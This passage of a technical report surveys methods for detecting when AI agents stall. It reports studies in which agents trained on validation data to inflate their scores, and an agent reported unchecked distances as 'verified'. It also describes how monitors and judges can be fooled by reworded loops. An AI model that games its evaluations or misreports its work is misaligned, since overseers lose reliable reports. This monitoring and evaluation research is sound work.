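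A more basic problem for stall detection is that every monitor in this section learns from a run's final result, and a run can stall and still succeed. In the stale-cache run, an alarm at step 8 would correctly identify a stall, but the test would count it as a false alarm because the agent fixes the bug at step 12. In a failed run, the label marks every step as a sign of failure, including the useful early ones. A monitor could therefore detect stalls well and still have a modest AUROC. Measuring how well it detects stalls would require labels for parts of a run, such as the success rates that Shen and colleagues obtained by restarting the agent from many points.

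## Research agents: telling improvement from lucky variation

A coding agent that fixes a bug can usually run a test that passes or fails. A research agent, such as one trying to train a more accurate model, gets a score that varies by chance, and nobody knows in advance how high the score can go. Most of its experiments won't beat the best earlier one, so a long stretch without improvement is normal. A failed experiment can still be progress if it rules out an explanation.

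The score can also rise when nothing has improved. Many research agents keep the variant with the highest score so far. A plot of that best score never falls, and chance alone makes it climb.

### How luck raises the best score

Suppose an agent tries n variants of a model that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus random noise, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The chance that one variant scores less than x points above the true score is Φ(x), the normal cumulative distribution. If the errors are independent, the chance that all n variants do so is

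Φ(x)^n

Setting this to one half gives the median lead of the best variant. For 10 variants, Φ(x) must be 0.933, so x is 1.50. For 100 variants, Φ(x) must be 0.993, so x is 2.46. The average leads are slightly higher, at 1.54 and 2.51, because luck sometimes produces a very high best score.

Each of the first t variants is equally likely to have the highest score, so variant t sets a new best with probability 1/t. Over 100 variants, the expected number of new bests after the first variant is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2.

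| Equal variants tried | Average lead of the best | Average number of new bests after the first trial | Lead that luck exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 3.9 |

An agent could therefore report four improvements and a total gain of 2.5 points without having improved anything. A patience rule doesn't reliably detect this. Among 100 equally good variants, the highest score is as likely to come in the second half as in the first, so an agent that has made no progress in 50 trials still has an even chance of a new best in the next 50.

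How much this matters depends on the noise. If a model is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on n random examples has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), which is 1 percentage point for 900 examples and 0.2 points for 20,000. Random choices during training add more noise. But similar models tend to get the same examples wrong, so their scores on one validation set move together, and a calculation that assumes independent errors overstates the effect of luck.

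### Repeats, held-out data and a rising threshold

Training each variant several times with different random seeds and averaging the scores reduces the noise. With four seeds, the noise halves, and the average lead of the best of 100 falls from 2.5 points to 1.25. This takes four times as much compute, but repeating only the leading variants takes less. The new scores should replace the old ones, because the agent picked those variants for their high first scores. If a variant's true score is 80 and it first scored 82.5, a repeat will score 80 on average, but the mean of the two scores will still be about 81.

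New seeds don't help if the luck comes from the validation set, because a model that happens to suit those examples may do well on them every time. Detecting this requires a held-out set of fresh examples, which the agent must use rarely. If the agent compares ten finalists on the held-out set and keeps the best, luck is again likely to have inflated the winning score.

The remaining remedy is to require a larger gain after more trials, as in the last column of the table. If the baseline's true score is known, a variant must beat it by 1.6 points after one trial and by 3.3 after a hundred to keep the chance of a false discovery at 5%. If the baseline score is also a single noisy measurement, the margin must be larger. A strict threshold misses small real gains, so it works best after repeats have reduced the noise.

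These calculations treat the variants as fixed in advance, but a research agent chooses each experiment after seeing the last result. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, handle this by restricting what the agent learns from the validation set. After each trial, their "ladder" returns a single bit, which tells the agent whether the new model beat the best so far. With the training data and random seeds fixed, the sequence of bits determines the agent's next model. Only a limited number of sequences are possible, so the error bound needs to cover only a limited number of models:

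ε_j = √( ln(2N_j / δ_j) / 2n )

Here ε_j is the largest expected gap between the validation score and the true score at the j-th improvement, n is the number of validation examples, and δ_j is the accepted chance that the bound fails. N_j is the number of ways to place the first j improvements among T trials. The first trial always counts as an improvement, so this equals the number of ways to choose the other j − 1 from the remaining T − 1 trials.

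With 5,000 examples, 50 trials, at most seven improvements and 95% confidence overall, the margin grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. A tighter version for classification gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points on five datasets. If the intervals around two models' scores don't overlap, the later model is a real improvement. A yes-or-no answer alone doesn't establish this, because a lucky variant also gets a "yes".

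Across eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, agents with only one-bit feedback did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw the full score.

### How far validation and test scores diverge

Under ordinary conditions, Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting. Their agents, based on Claude Opus, ran for up to several hundred iterations per task, and validation and held-out scores stayed close throughout. This is consistent with the calculation above. Most of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, so there was little sampling noise, and many of the changes produced gains large enough to distinguish from it.

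The researchers then gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. Agents often trained on the validation examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score.

A reproduction test caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints. One model summarised the agent's strategy in at most 128 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from only that summary and the training data. A summary that short has room for a good strategy, such as a choice of architecture and optimiser, but not for the details of particular validation examples. The test wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, a false-positive rate of about 9%. Each test requires a new training run, and the method may be less accurate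 when overfitting is subtler than in these deliberate cases.

Sometimes the evaluation is unreliable. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents on 30 machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle. In earlier systems, each agent split the data and reported its own validation score, so a variant could win because it got an easy split. Bugs could also produce a perfect score, which no later variant could beat. *AIRA2* uses one fixed split for all variants, hides the labels and computes the scores outside the agent's workspace. It also keeps a separate set of examples for choosing the final model.

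The next table gives the average percentile rank among the human competitors, using Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight workers | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents evaluate their own work | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Eight workers that don't share results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One worker that builds on its earlier results | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

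When agents evaluated their own work, their test results did not improve over another 48 hours. With fixed, hidden evaluation, their rank rose by about four points over the same period. Choosing the final model on a separate set of examples gave almost the same result as using the examples that guided the search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorisation of the validation data, caused the decline that earlier studies had called overfitting. The experiment changed several parts of the evaluation at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

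The third row is close to the best-of-many case, because each worker started from scratch after every submission. Its results levelled off after about nine hours, while workers that shared results kept improving. An agent can therefore plateau because of how it searches, even when better solutions exist.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap across a wider range of research tasks. It ran six agent designs, all using GPT-5.4, three times on each of 18 tasks. Each run had 100 experiments and ended with a single test of the variant with the best validation score. It expressed each improvement as a fraction of the full range of the task's metric.

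| Agent design | Average test improvement | Average validation–test gap |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.040 |

The average gap between validation and test scores ranged from 13% to 30% of the average improvement. Because the gap is an absolute difference, it includes cases where the test score was higher, so it doesn't directly measure how much the agents overfitted.

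The step at which an agent reaches its best validation score also helps distinguish improvement from luck. If all 100 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would come at about step 50 on average. For The AI Scientist v1, which pursues separate ideas without feedback between them, the average was step 49. For Autoresearch, which makes one change at a time and keeps only those that raise the score, it was step 91. Luck in independent trials wouldn't produce such a late average, so Autoresearch's scores must have trended upward, although some of that trend could be gradual overfitting. The average of 49 doesn't rule out progress by The AI Scientist v1, which may have found its real gains early.

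Zou and colleagues also used a plateau as a signal to change strategy. Their AdaptiveSearch agent starts like Autoresearch and switches to exploring several branches when the validation score hasn't risen for a set number of steps. It had the highest average improvement, at 0.208, but its lead over The AI Scientist v2 was small. They designed the agent after studying results on the same 18 tasks, so AdaptiveSearch needs to be tested on new ones.

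### Different code, different ideas and better results

When the score is unreliable, counting how many different things a research agent tries is a poor substitute, because the agent can write very different programs for the same idea or test a new idea by changing one line.

To measure code diversity, Zou and colleagues used the model GraphCodeBERT to turn each version of the code into a list of numbers that reflects its structure, then grouped similar versions and counted the groups. The number of groups per valid step had almost no correlation with test improvement (0.012, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Agents that moved further from the original code did slightly better (correlation 0.115), as did agents whose changes followed fewer directions.

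Those two weak relationships may be due to chance. The study tested 12 measures, and correcting for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.004, but the two relationships had p-values of 0.039 and 0.011. Pooling the tasks is also a problem, as it was for failure monitors, because every agent made large gains on the task of removing knowledge from a model and almost none on the private training task.

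The benchmark's first paper, *FML-bench* (2025), had reported that more diverse exploration was associated with better results on five tasks. The larger study didn't confirm this.

The diversity of ideas may matter more. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, analysed 11,000 runs on 75 Kaggle contests. They recorded which model architecture the agent planned to use in each of its first five drafts, and calculated the entropy of these choices:

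H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of drafts that use architecture i. If every draft uses the same architecture, H is 0, and if the drafts are split evenly between four, it is 2. Entropy had a correlation of 0.57 with the share of contests in which the agent won a medal.

Much of this correlation may reflect the strength of the models. The results fell into two clusters, with o3 and two other OpenAI models high on both measures and three weaker models low on both. The researchers also calculated entropy across all the contests together, so an agent could score highly by choosing a suitable architecture for each contest, even if its five drafts for any one contest were alike. When they counted architectures within each contest, the stronger models used 3.5 different ones in their first drafts and the weaker models used 2.8.

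A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed the prompts of two agents based on DeepSeek R1 to ask for similar ideas, then ran the agents on 22 contests with ten seeds each. The share of contests in which an agent tried at most two architectures rose from 40% to 70%. Medal rates fell from 45.5% to 38.6% for one agent and from 47.0% to 38.6% for the other.

Around half of that fall came from two contests on converting written text to its spoken form. The low-diversity agents kept trying to train the same language model, T5, and kept running out of time. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but then succeeded with something else. Diversity seems to have helped partly by giving agents more chances to find an idea they could carry out. The new prompt also removed instructions to vary how complex the solutions were, which may explain some of the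 difference.

More ideas don't always lead to better results. In *MLRC-Bench* (2025), giving a GPT-4o agent extra ideas from another AI system or from people didn't consistently improve its performance. Better ideas aren't necessarily more varied, either. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that stronger models produced better individual ideas but added less and less variety. Counting different ideas can show that an agent has stopped exploring, but only results on fresh data show whether the exploration is working.

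### Agents locked into an early assumption

An agent can also run many different experiments that all rest on the same wrong assumption. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this in-context locking. It tests agents in three artificial worlds whose hidden rules they must discover. In one world, the agent walks around a grid and must work out how each of five letters affects its score or energy. The paper found that agents often fixed on an early pattern and then tried only a narrow range of familiar actions.

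As evidence, the researchers measured the model's token entropy, applying the formula above to the probabilities of the next token. Entropy is 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely, and 0.08 bits if one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. For GLM-4.5, an open model, the median entropy fell during the runs in all three worlds, then rose near the end. The researchers attribute the fall to locking and the final rise to uncertainty about the answer.

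The fall fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. An agent that has correctly worked out the rules should also become more certain, and text becomes easier to predict when the history contains many similar tool calls. Luo and colleagues show the trend for one model and don't compare successful runs with failed ones, so these measurements don't provide an alarm threshold.

Another of their experiments shows more directly that activity can grow without new discoveries. They varied the number of hidden rules in the grid from one to five and let GLM-4.5 explore for as long as it chose. The average number of tool calls rose from about 46 with one rule to 88 with five, while the score fell from 34.4% to 5.6% of the maximum. So the agent identified an average of 0.34 rules when there was one to find and 0.28 when there were five.

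Longer budgets didn't reliably help either. In the grid world, the average score was highest with 125 steps (7.3 out of 100) and slightly lower with 150 (6.6). In a world about alien genetics, it was highest with the smallest budget, 25 steps. Results improved when the harness cleared the full history near the context limit and had the agent continue from its own notes, so the accumulated history was probably part of the problem. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

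### Useful errors and silent ones

A process reward model could in principle recognise a useful experiment regardless of its score. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three general process reward models on data analysis and found that they made two kinds of mistake.

General reward models gave low scores to necessary trial and error, even in runs that reached the right answer. In one run, the agent guessed that a table had a column called "dataset" and got an error. It then knew the guess was wrong, so it could look up the real name and continue.

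The reward models also missed silent errors, where code runs without complaint but gives a wrong result. One agent wrote that it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone around proposed roads and saved the map. The program reported success, but the zone wasn't on the map. A reward model that reads only the code and its output can't detect the omission.

Qiu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, DataPRM, to avoid both mistakes. It can run its own code to inspect the data, and it can ask other models about images and documents. It gives each step one of three scores:

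- 1 for a sound step that advances the solution
- 0.5 for an error that the agent can correct from the feedback
- 0 for an error that leads to a dead end

To test it, they generated up to 16 solutions per task and had each method choose one. The table shows how often each method chose correctly on DABStep, a set of 450 data-analysis questions.

| Method of choosing | 4 solutions | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
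|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.2% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| Most common answer | 34.7% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| The agent's own model as judge | 35.6% | 37.6% | 39.8% |
| DataPRM | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |

None of the general process reward models beat simply taking the most common answer. The 72-billion-parameter model was less accurate when choosing from 16 solutions than from 8, another case of a wider choice favouring overrated candidates.

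When choosing among 16 solutions, DataPRM got about 13 more questions right than picking the most common answer did, which is a modest lead. It got about five fewer questions right without the middle score of 0.5, which is weak evidence that this score helps. An agent that guesses one wrong column name after another could get 0.5 each time, so a stall detector also has to check whether the agent recovers from the errors this score marks as recoverable.

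### Counting new evidence in a literature search

An agent that searches the literature has no validation score, and novelty is an especially misleading sign of progress. For example, an agent trying to find out whether a city's new bus lanes shortened journeys can keep running new queries and opening pages it hasn't read without learning anything.

| Query | New pages | What they contain | New supported facts |
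|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | The city's report, which gives an average saving of four minutes | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | News articles that repeat the figure from the report | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | Bus lanes in other cities | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | The bus company's data, which show a saving of one minute outside rush hour | 1 |

A count of new pages makes query 2 look much better than query 4. A harness could count supported facts instead, along the following lines:

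1. List the questions that the search needs to answer, and add to the list as new ones arise.
2. For each page, record any claim that bears on one of these questions, together with the passage that supports it.
3. Check that the passage is really on the page, which a program can do, and that it supports the claim, which needs a person or a judge model.
4. Merge claims that mean the same thing, and trace each one to its original source. Seven articles based on one report count as one source.
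5. Record a gain when a page adds a new fact, or an independent source that confirms or contradicts an old one.

This is an untested sketch, and an agent could inflate the count by splitting one fact into five. The count would also miss some useful failures. If the agent searches a complete register of trials and finds none on its topic, that absence is evidence, so the harness should record it as a fact, along with the search that supports it.

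The same records can give a rough estimate of how much remains to be found. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics, puts the chance that the next observation is something new at

f₁ / N

where N is the number of observations so far and f₁ is the number of items that have appeared exactly once. If the agent has found 50 independent mentions of relevant facts, and five of those facts have appeared only once, the chance that the next mention will be new is about 10%. The estimate assumes that later searches will resemble earlier ones. A low figure can therefore mean that the agent has covered the topic or that it keeps searching the same small part of it, and a few queries in a different database or language can help to tell which.

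## Testing a detector before relying on it

A detector's published accuracy applies to the agents, tasks and labels of one study. Anyone who plans to act on its alarms should test it on their own runs, starting from what an alarm will trigger. A false alarm does little harm if it only adds a warning to the history, but if it ends the run, it can stop an agent that would have succeeded.

A false alarm from Lee and Choi's repetition rule leads to only one extra model call. A harness that used the same rule to end runs would need a much stricter threshold. How the harness responds to an alarm also determines how early the alarm must come, since an alarm on the last step of a stall is too late to save any steps.

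### Labelling stretches of real runs

A run can stall and still succeed, so the test needs labels for stretches of steps as well as for whole runs. One workable procedure is:

1. Collect complete runs by the agent that the detector will watch, with several runs per task and plenty of successes.
2. Cut out stretches of about ten steps. Choose some at random, to estimate how common stalls are, and choose others because they are hard to judge.
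3. Have two people label each stretch separately as stalled, healthy or unclear. They should see the next few steps, which may reveal whether the agent used what it learned, but not the run's final result.
4. Check some of the labels by restarting the agent many times from both ends of a stretch and comparing the success rates.
5. Set the detector's threshold on one group of tasks and test it on another.

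The restarts come closest to measuring a stall as defined, but they take a lot of compute. With 50 restarts from each end and success rates of about 30%, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 9 percentage points. That is small enough to confirm the jump from 0.25 to 0.70 in the stale-cache run, but too large to distinguish a small gain from none.

*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can do some of the routine work. It turns logs in six formats into ordered lists of steps and gives a person and a model the same labelling questions. Two models agreed on 91% of labels in one set of runs, but they could both make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't replace the restarts.

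### AgentProcessBench

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs in which people labeled all 8,509 steps. The runs cover 200 tasks, 50 from each of four benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages), GAIA (web research), BFCL (tool use over several turns) and tau2-bench (customer service). Five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted each task.

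Every step has one of three labels:

- **+1** means that the step is correct and moves the task forward. It may reduce uncertainty or correct an earlier mistake.
- **0** means that the step is reasonable but has little effect, such as a redundant restatement or a request to a valid page that fails to load.
- **−1** means that the step is wrong or harmful. This includes misreading a result, and repeating a failed action without a real change of strategy.

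After a wrong step, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an independent part of the task.

Two annotators labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps, then settled the rest by discussion. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.767, which implies a chance agreement of about 53%. The annotators could also see labels suggested by three language models, which may have made their own labels more similar. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps.

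Fan and colleagues then had 20 language models label the same runs. The table gives six of the results, averaged over the four sources. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest of these.

| Model | Steps labelled correctly | First error located correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
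| GPT-5.2, with thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

A program that labeled every BFCL step +1 would beat 17 of the 20 models on those steps, because roughly 76% of them have that label.

The study breaks down the errors of two models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking. Both gave +1 too often and had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they tended to mistake for useful ones. Fan and colleagues say this is because whether a search was useful often depends on what the agent later does with the result.

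This confusion is serious for a stall detector because an agent that keeps opening pages and learning nothing produces mostly neutral steps, and a judge that labels them useful will report steady progress. Overall accuracy hides the problem because only 2.6% to 10.2% of steps are neutral, depending on the source and on whether the runs succeeded. A test should therefore report accuracy on neutral steps separately.

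The models also did worse on the longest quarter of runs from each source, where step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points and accuracy at locating the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Even the failed tau2-bench runs average only about 16 steps, so performance on runs of several hundred steps could be worse still.

### Evidence that agents had and didn't use

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs in which several agents with different roles worked on one task. It traces each failure back to the earliest mistake that led to it. The typical mistake came 18% of the way through the run.

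In 68 of the runs (72%), a message or tool result contradicted the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified.

A detector could look for such contradictions, like the repeated assertion failures in the stale-cache run. But every run in the study failed, so the study doesn't show how often successful agents also ignore contradicting evidence, which is needed to work out the detector's false-positive rate.

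The labels need checking too. A language model, Claude, wrote all of them, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how well they agree with people's labels. In 88 of the runs, people had earlier marked the decisive mistake, and Claude's choice fell within one step of theirs 59% of the time. The two labels are defined slightly differently, so some disagreement is expected.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or other faulty state. Typically, the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the belief behind the loop, so the loop came back in a different form. A test should therefore continue after the first alarm, because a detector that catches the original loop may miss the reworded one.

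### What existing labels measure

Labels in other datasets may be less suited to stall detection than they look. In *CodeTracer* (2026), the same behaviour can get a different label depending on how the run ended. Annotators mark redundant steps in successful runs, such as rereading a file, but in failed runs they trace the error backwards and can label a critical step as "unproductive looping".

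*TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives labels from outcomes. It groups similar steps from many runs of one task and calls a group a trap if runs that pass through it tend to fail. Annotators read 50 of these traps and judged 36% to be exploration and 16% to be productive progress. A detector trained on such labels would learn to flag a lot of healthy work.

Outcomes can also depend on faults outside the agent. Wang and colleagues found that a content filter at the model's provider had cut off 26 of 58 runs by one system, Magentic-One. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset counts them as failures regardless of how the work was going.

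| Source of labels | What the label records | Why it differs from a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Usefulness of each step | Correct steps can lead nowhere together, and a healthy stretch can include neutral or wrong ones |
| Wang and colleagues | The error that led to failure | An agent can make an error and still advance, or stall without making a new one |
| Chen and colleagues | Repetition of a call and its observation | Six different edits can be useless, and repeated checks on a build can be sensible |
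| *CodeTracer* | Redundancy in successes, causes of error in failures | The label depends on how the run ended |
| Nian and colleagues | Outcomes of runs that passed through similar steps | A useful step can belong to a run that fails later |

None of these labels records whether a stretch of steps raised the agent's chance of success, but they are useful for finding stretches to label.

### Hard cases on both sides

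A random sample will contain many easy cases, so the test also needs productive repeats and varied dead ends. It helps to pair cases that look alike but should get opposite verdicts:

| What the steps look like | Healthy version | Stalled version |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Checking a build that later finishes | Waiting for a reply to a message that went to the wrong person |
| Editing and rerunning tests | Fewer tests fail each time | The same assertion fails after every edit |
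| Trying different settings | The error falls from one setting to the next | Earlier results have already ruled out the setting as the cause |
| Opening new pages | The pages add independent evidence | The pages all repeat one report |

The misdirected message is a real case that Wang and colleagues describe. An agent in a simulated company needed to ask a coworker a question. It changed the name on its own chat account to the coworker's, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer.

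The number of productive repeats in a sample depends on the task. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated if the agent has already taken the same action in the same state at least twice. In a household text game, 14 of the 44 runs with such repeats succeeded, compared with 3 of 64 in a set of map-reading tasks. Anyone choosing a detector's threshold on the map tasks would have seen hardly any productive repeats.

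A tester can also create pairs by inserting stalls into healthy runs, then compare the detector's alarm rates on the two versions. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why the healthy versions are needed. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct customer-service runs and gave a judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, and it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text it read was identical. Another judge flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 correct ones.

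However, inserted faults can be too easy to find. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that reads each step on its own. It found the inserted error in all 311 runs of a text-game agent. On a second dataset, a similar classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The inserted and natural errors came from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the difference. Most of the stalls in a test should still come from real runs.

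### Simple baselines

A detector should beat rules that take minutes to write, such as flagging every stretch after step 50 or counting exact repeats. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compared several detectors on 660 customer-service runs. The number of steps predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.716, while a cycle detector scored 0.670. The cycle detector, an approach described in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025), looks for recurring sequences of calls and then checks whether their content is similar.

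The comparison is a little unfair to the cycle detector, because in most of the failures the agent gave up, which involves no repetition. These scores also pool different tasks, and a stall detector should have to beat its baselines on AUROC computed within each task.

A baseline's strength can vary by kind of task. Transcript length had an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer, and 0.456 on retail tasks, where they didn't. The tester should therefore fit and report each baseline separately for each kind of task.

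Counting words can also be surprisingly effective. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge to find places where a coding agent admits a problem and then carries on without resolving it. The judge flagged 16 of 44 runs, of which 15 failed. A program that counted words such as "but", "wait" and "contradicts" also flagged 16 runs, of which 14 failed. Unlike the program, the judge could also quote the problem that the agent had ignored.

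### Errors per step and per run

Stalled steps are usually a minority, so even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 5% of steps are stalled, and a detector flags 80% of stalled steps and 5% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 steps, it raises on average 40 correct alarms (80% of 50) and 47.5 false ones (5% of 950), so only about 46% of its alarms are correct.

| Steps that are stalled | Stalled steps flagged | Healthy steps flagged | Alarms that are correct |
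|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% |

On a test set with equal numbers of stalled and healthy steps, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, which would hide this problem. The random sample in the labelling procedure is therefore needed to estimate how common stalls are.

False alarms also add up over a run. At a rate of 1% per healthy step, with independent errors, the chance of at least one in a healthy run of 200 steps is

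1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

To keep that chance at 10%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one healthy step in 1,900.

A detector's errors tend to cluster, which changes how many healthy runs it flags. A false-positive rate of 1% per step means an average of two wrongly flagged steps per 200-step run. If these come in bursts of ten, a run has an average of 0.2 bursts, and only about 18% of healthy runs have any. The per-step rate would be the same if the errors were spread out, so the tester has to measure the per-run rate directly.

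One long run can also dominate a count of steps. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports a group of failed runs in which 26.7% of all steps were checks on earlier work. The share was only 3.4% when every run had equal weight, because a single run contained 211 of the 217 checks. Catching one very long loop can inflate a detector's recall in the same way.

To control false alarms over a whole run, a tester can set the threshold from the peak risk score of each healthy run. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) proves that this works for runs of any length if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Suppose the tester has 100 healthy runs and wants 95% confidence that at most 10% of future healthy runs will raise an alarm. The threshold is then the fifth-highest of the 100 peak risk scores. The tester needs at least 29 healthy runs to meet this target.

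Treating a score as a probability doesn't give the same protection. On HotpotQA, Sadhuka and colleagues rejected a run whenever a judge's estimate of success fell below 0.40, aiming to reject at most 40% of successful runs. The rule rejected 60% of them. A threshold based on peak scores rejected only 12% of successful runs, but it caught only 36% of failures. When a small classifier first combined all of a run's scores so far, the peak method caught 78% of failures and rejected 31% of successful runs. The study treats every successful run as healthy, but a test for stalls should instead use runs without a stall.

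Testing a detector on a small number of healthy runs leaves a lot of uncertainty about its false-positive rate. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms in 100 healthy runs, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs had faults, only 55% of its alarms would be correct.

### The rewording test

None of these error rates shows how easily a detector loses track of a loop when its surface changes. To test this, a tester can rewrite stalls without changing their effects:

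1. Take stretches of real runs that contain a known loop, and measure the detector's recall.
2. Make copies with changed file names, reworded messages, equivalent commands, or a different order of independent steps.
3. Replay the commands in a copy of the environment to confirm that they have the same effects as before.
4. Measure recall again and report the fall for each kind of change.
5. Make the same changes to healthy stretches, to see whether false alarms rise.

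If the detector finds 80 of 100 loops before the tester changes their wording and names, and 50 afterwards, recall has fallen by 30 percentage points. The changes must differ from one repeat to the next. If an agent runs the same search five times and the tester renames the file the same way in every call, the five calls still match each other, and a detector that compares fingerprints still catches them. Wording each search differently while keeping the results the same tests whether the detector can recognize a loop when the calls don't match.

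Software engineers call this general approach metamorphic testing. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies it to agents and defines it as checking properties that must hold across related inputs. For example, *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) adds comments, unused variables and other harmless code to programs and tests whether models still find the same bug.

Nobody seems to have published such a test for stalls or directly measured how often surface variation causes these detectors to miss one. In the two closest studies, the detectors still worked well after rewording.

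Pandya and colleagues reworded the agent's reasoning in eight runs that their judge had flagged, softening words such as "however" and "contradicts". The judge still flagged all eight. With so few runs, the true rate at which it flags reworded runs could be as low as 63%. Claude did both the rewriting and the judging, which may have helped the judge, and the tool calls stayed the same.

Xu and Gao ran a larger test, although it measured whether judges could locate an inserted error. Another model reworded the reasoning at the faulty step in 285 runs. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 5, and both changes were small enough that they could be due to chance.

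Judges trained on the benchmark's labels had a different weakness. In the original runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, a side effect of how the benchmark's makers had inserted the error. Four trained judges located the error in 99.7% to 100% of these runs. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, compared with at most 9 for the untrained judges in the same test. Rewording the faulty step had not lowered accuracy for the two trained judges they checked, so a test that only changed the wording would have missed the problem.

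## What to do when a run appears stalled

An alarm is useful only if responding to it rescues more runs than it spoils, or saves enough compute to make up for the loss. A harness can respond in six main ways, which differ in how much of the old run they keep.

| Response | Message history | Edits to files | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Kept | Kept | The agent spends the rest of its budget on a dead end |
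| Send a reminder | Kept, plus a general warning | Kept | The agent ignores it or drops a sound approach |
| Give corrective feedback | Kept, plus specific advice | Kept | The advice is wrong |
| Hand over to a stronger model | Kept, summarised or dropped | Usually kept | The new model inherits a wrong idea, at a higher price |
| Restart from nothing | Dropped | Dropped | The new attempt has to repeat useful work |
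| Restart with the work saved | Dropped | Offered to the new attempt | The saved edits are wrong |

The right response depends on why the run is failing. Shi and Assunção propose a retry when a capable agent has a bad run, a stronger model when the current one is too weak, and stopping or asking a person when the task is too hard. In their data, 448 of 994 failures were on issues that none of the seven models solved, so switching among those models could not have helped. A monitor that predicts only whether a run will fail doesn't show which cause applies.

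### When a fresh start pays

Suppose the agent has a fixed budget of B tokens and has used b of them when the alarm comes. Restarting raises the chance of success only if

R(B − b) > V(h)

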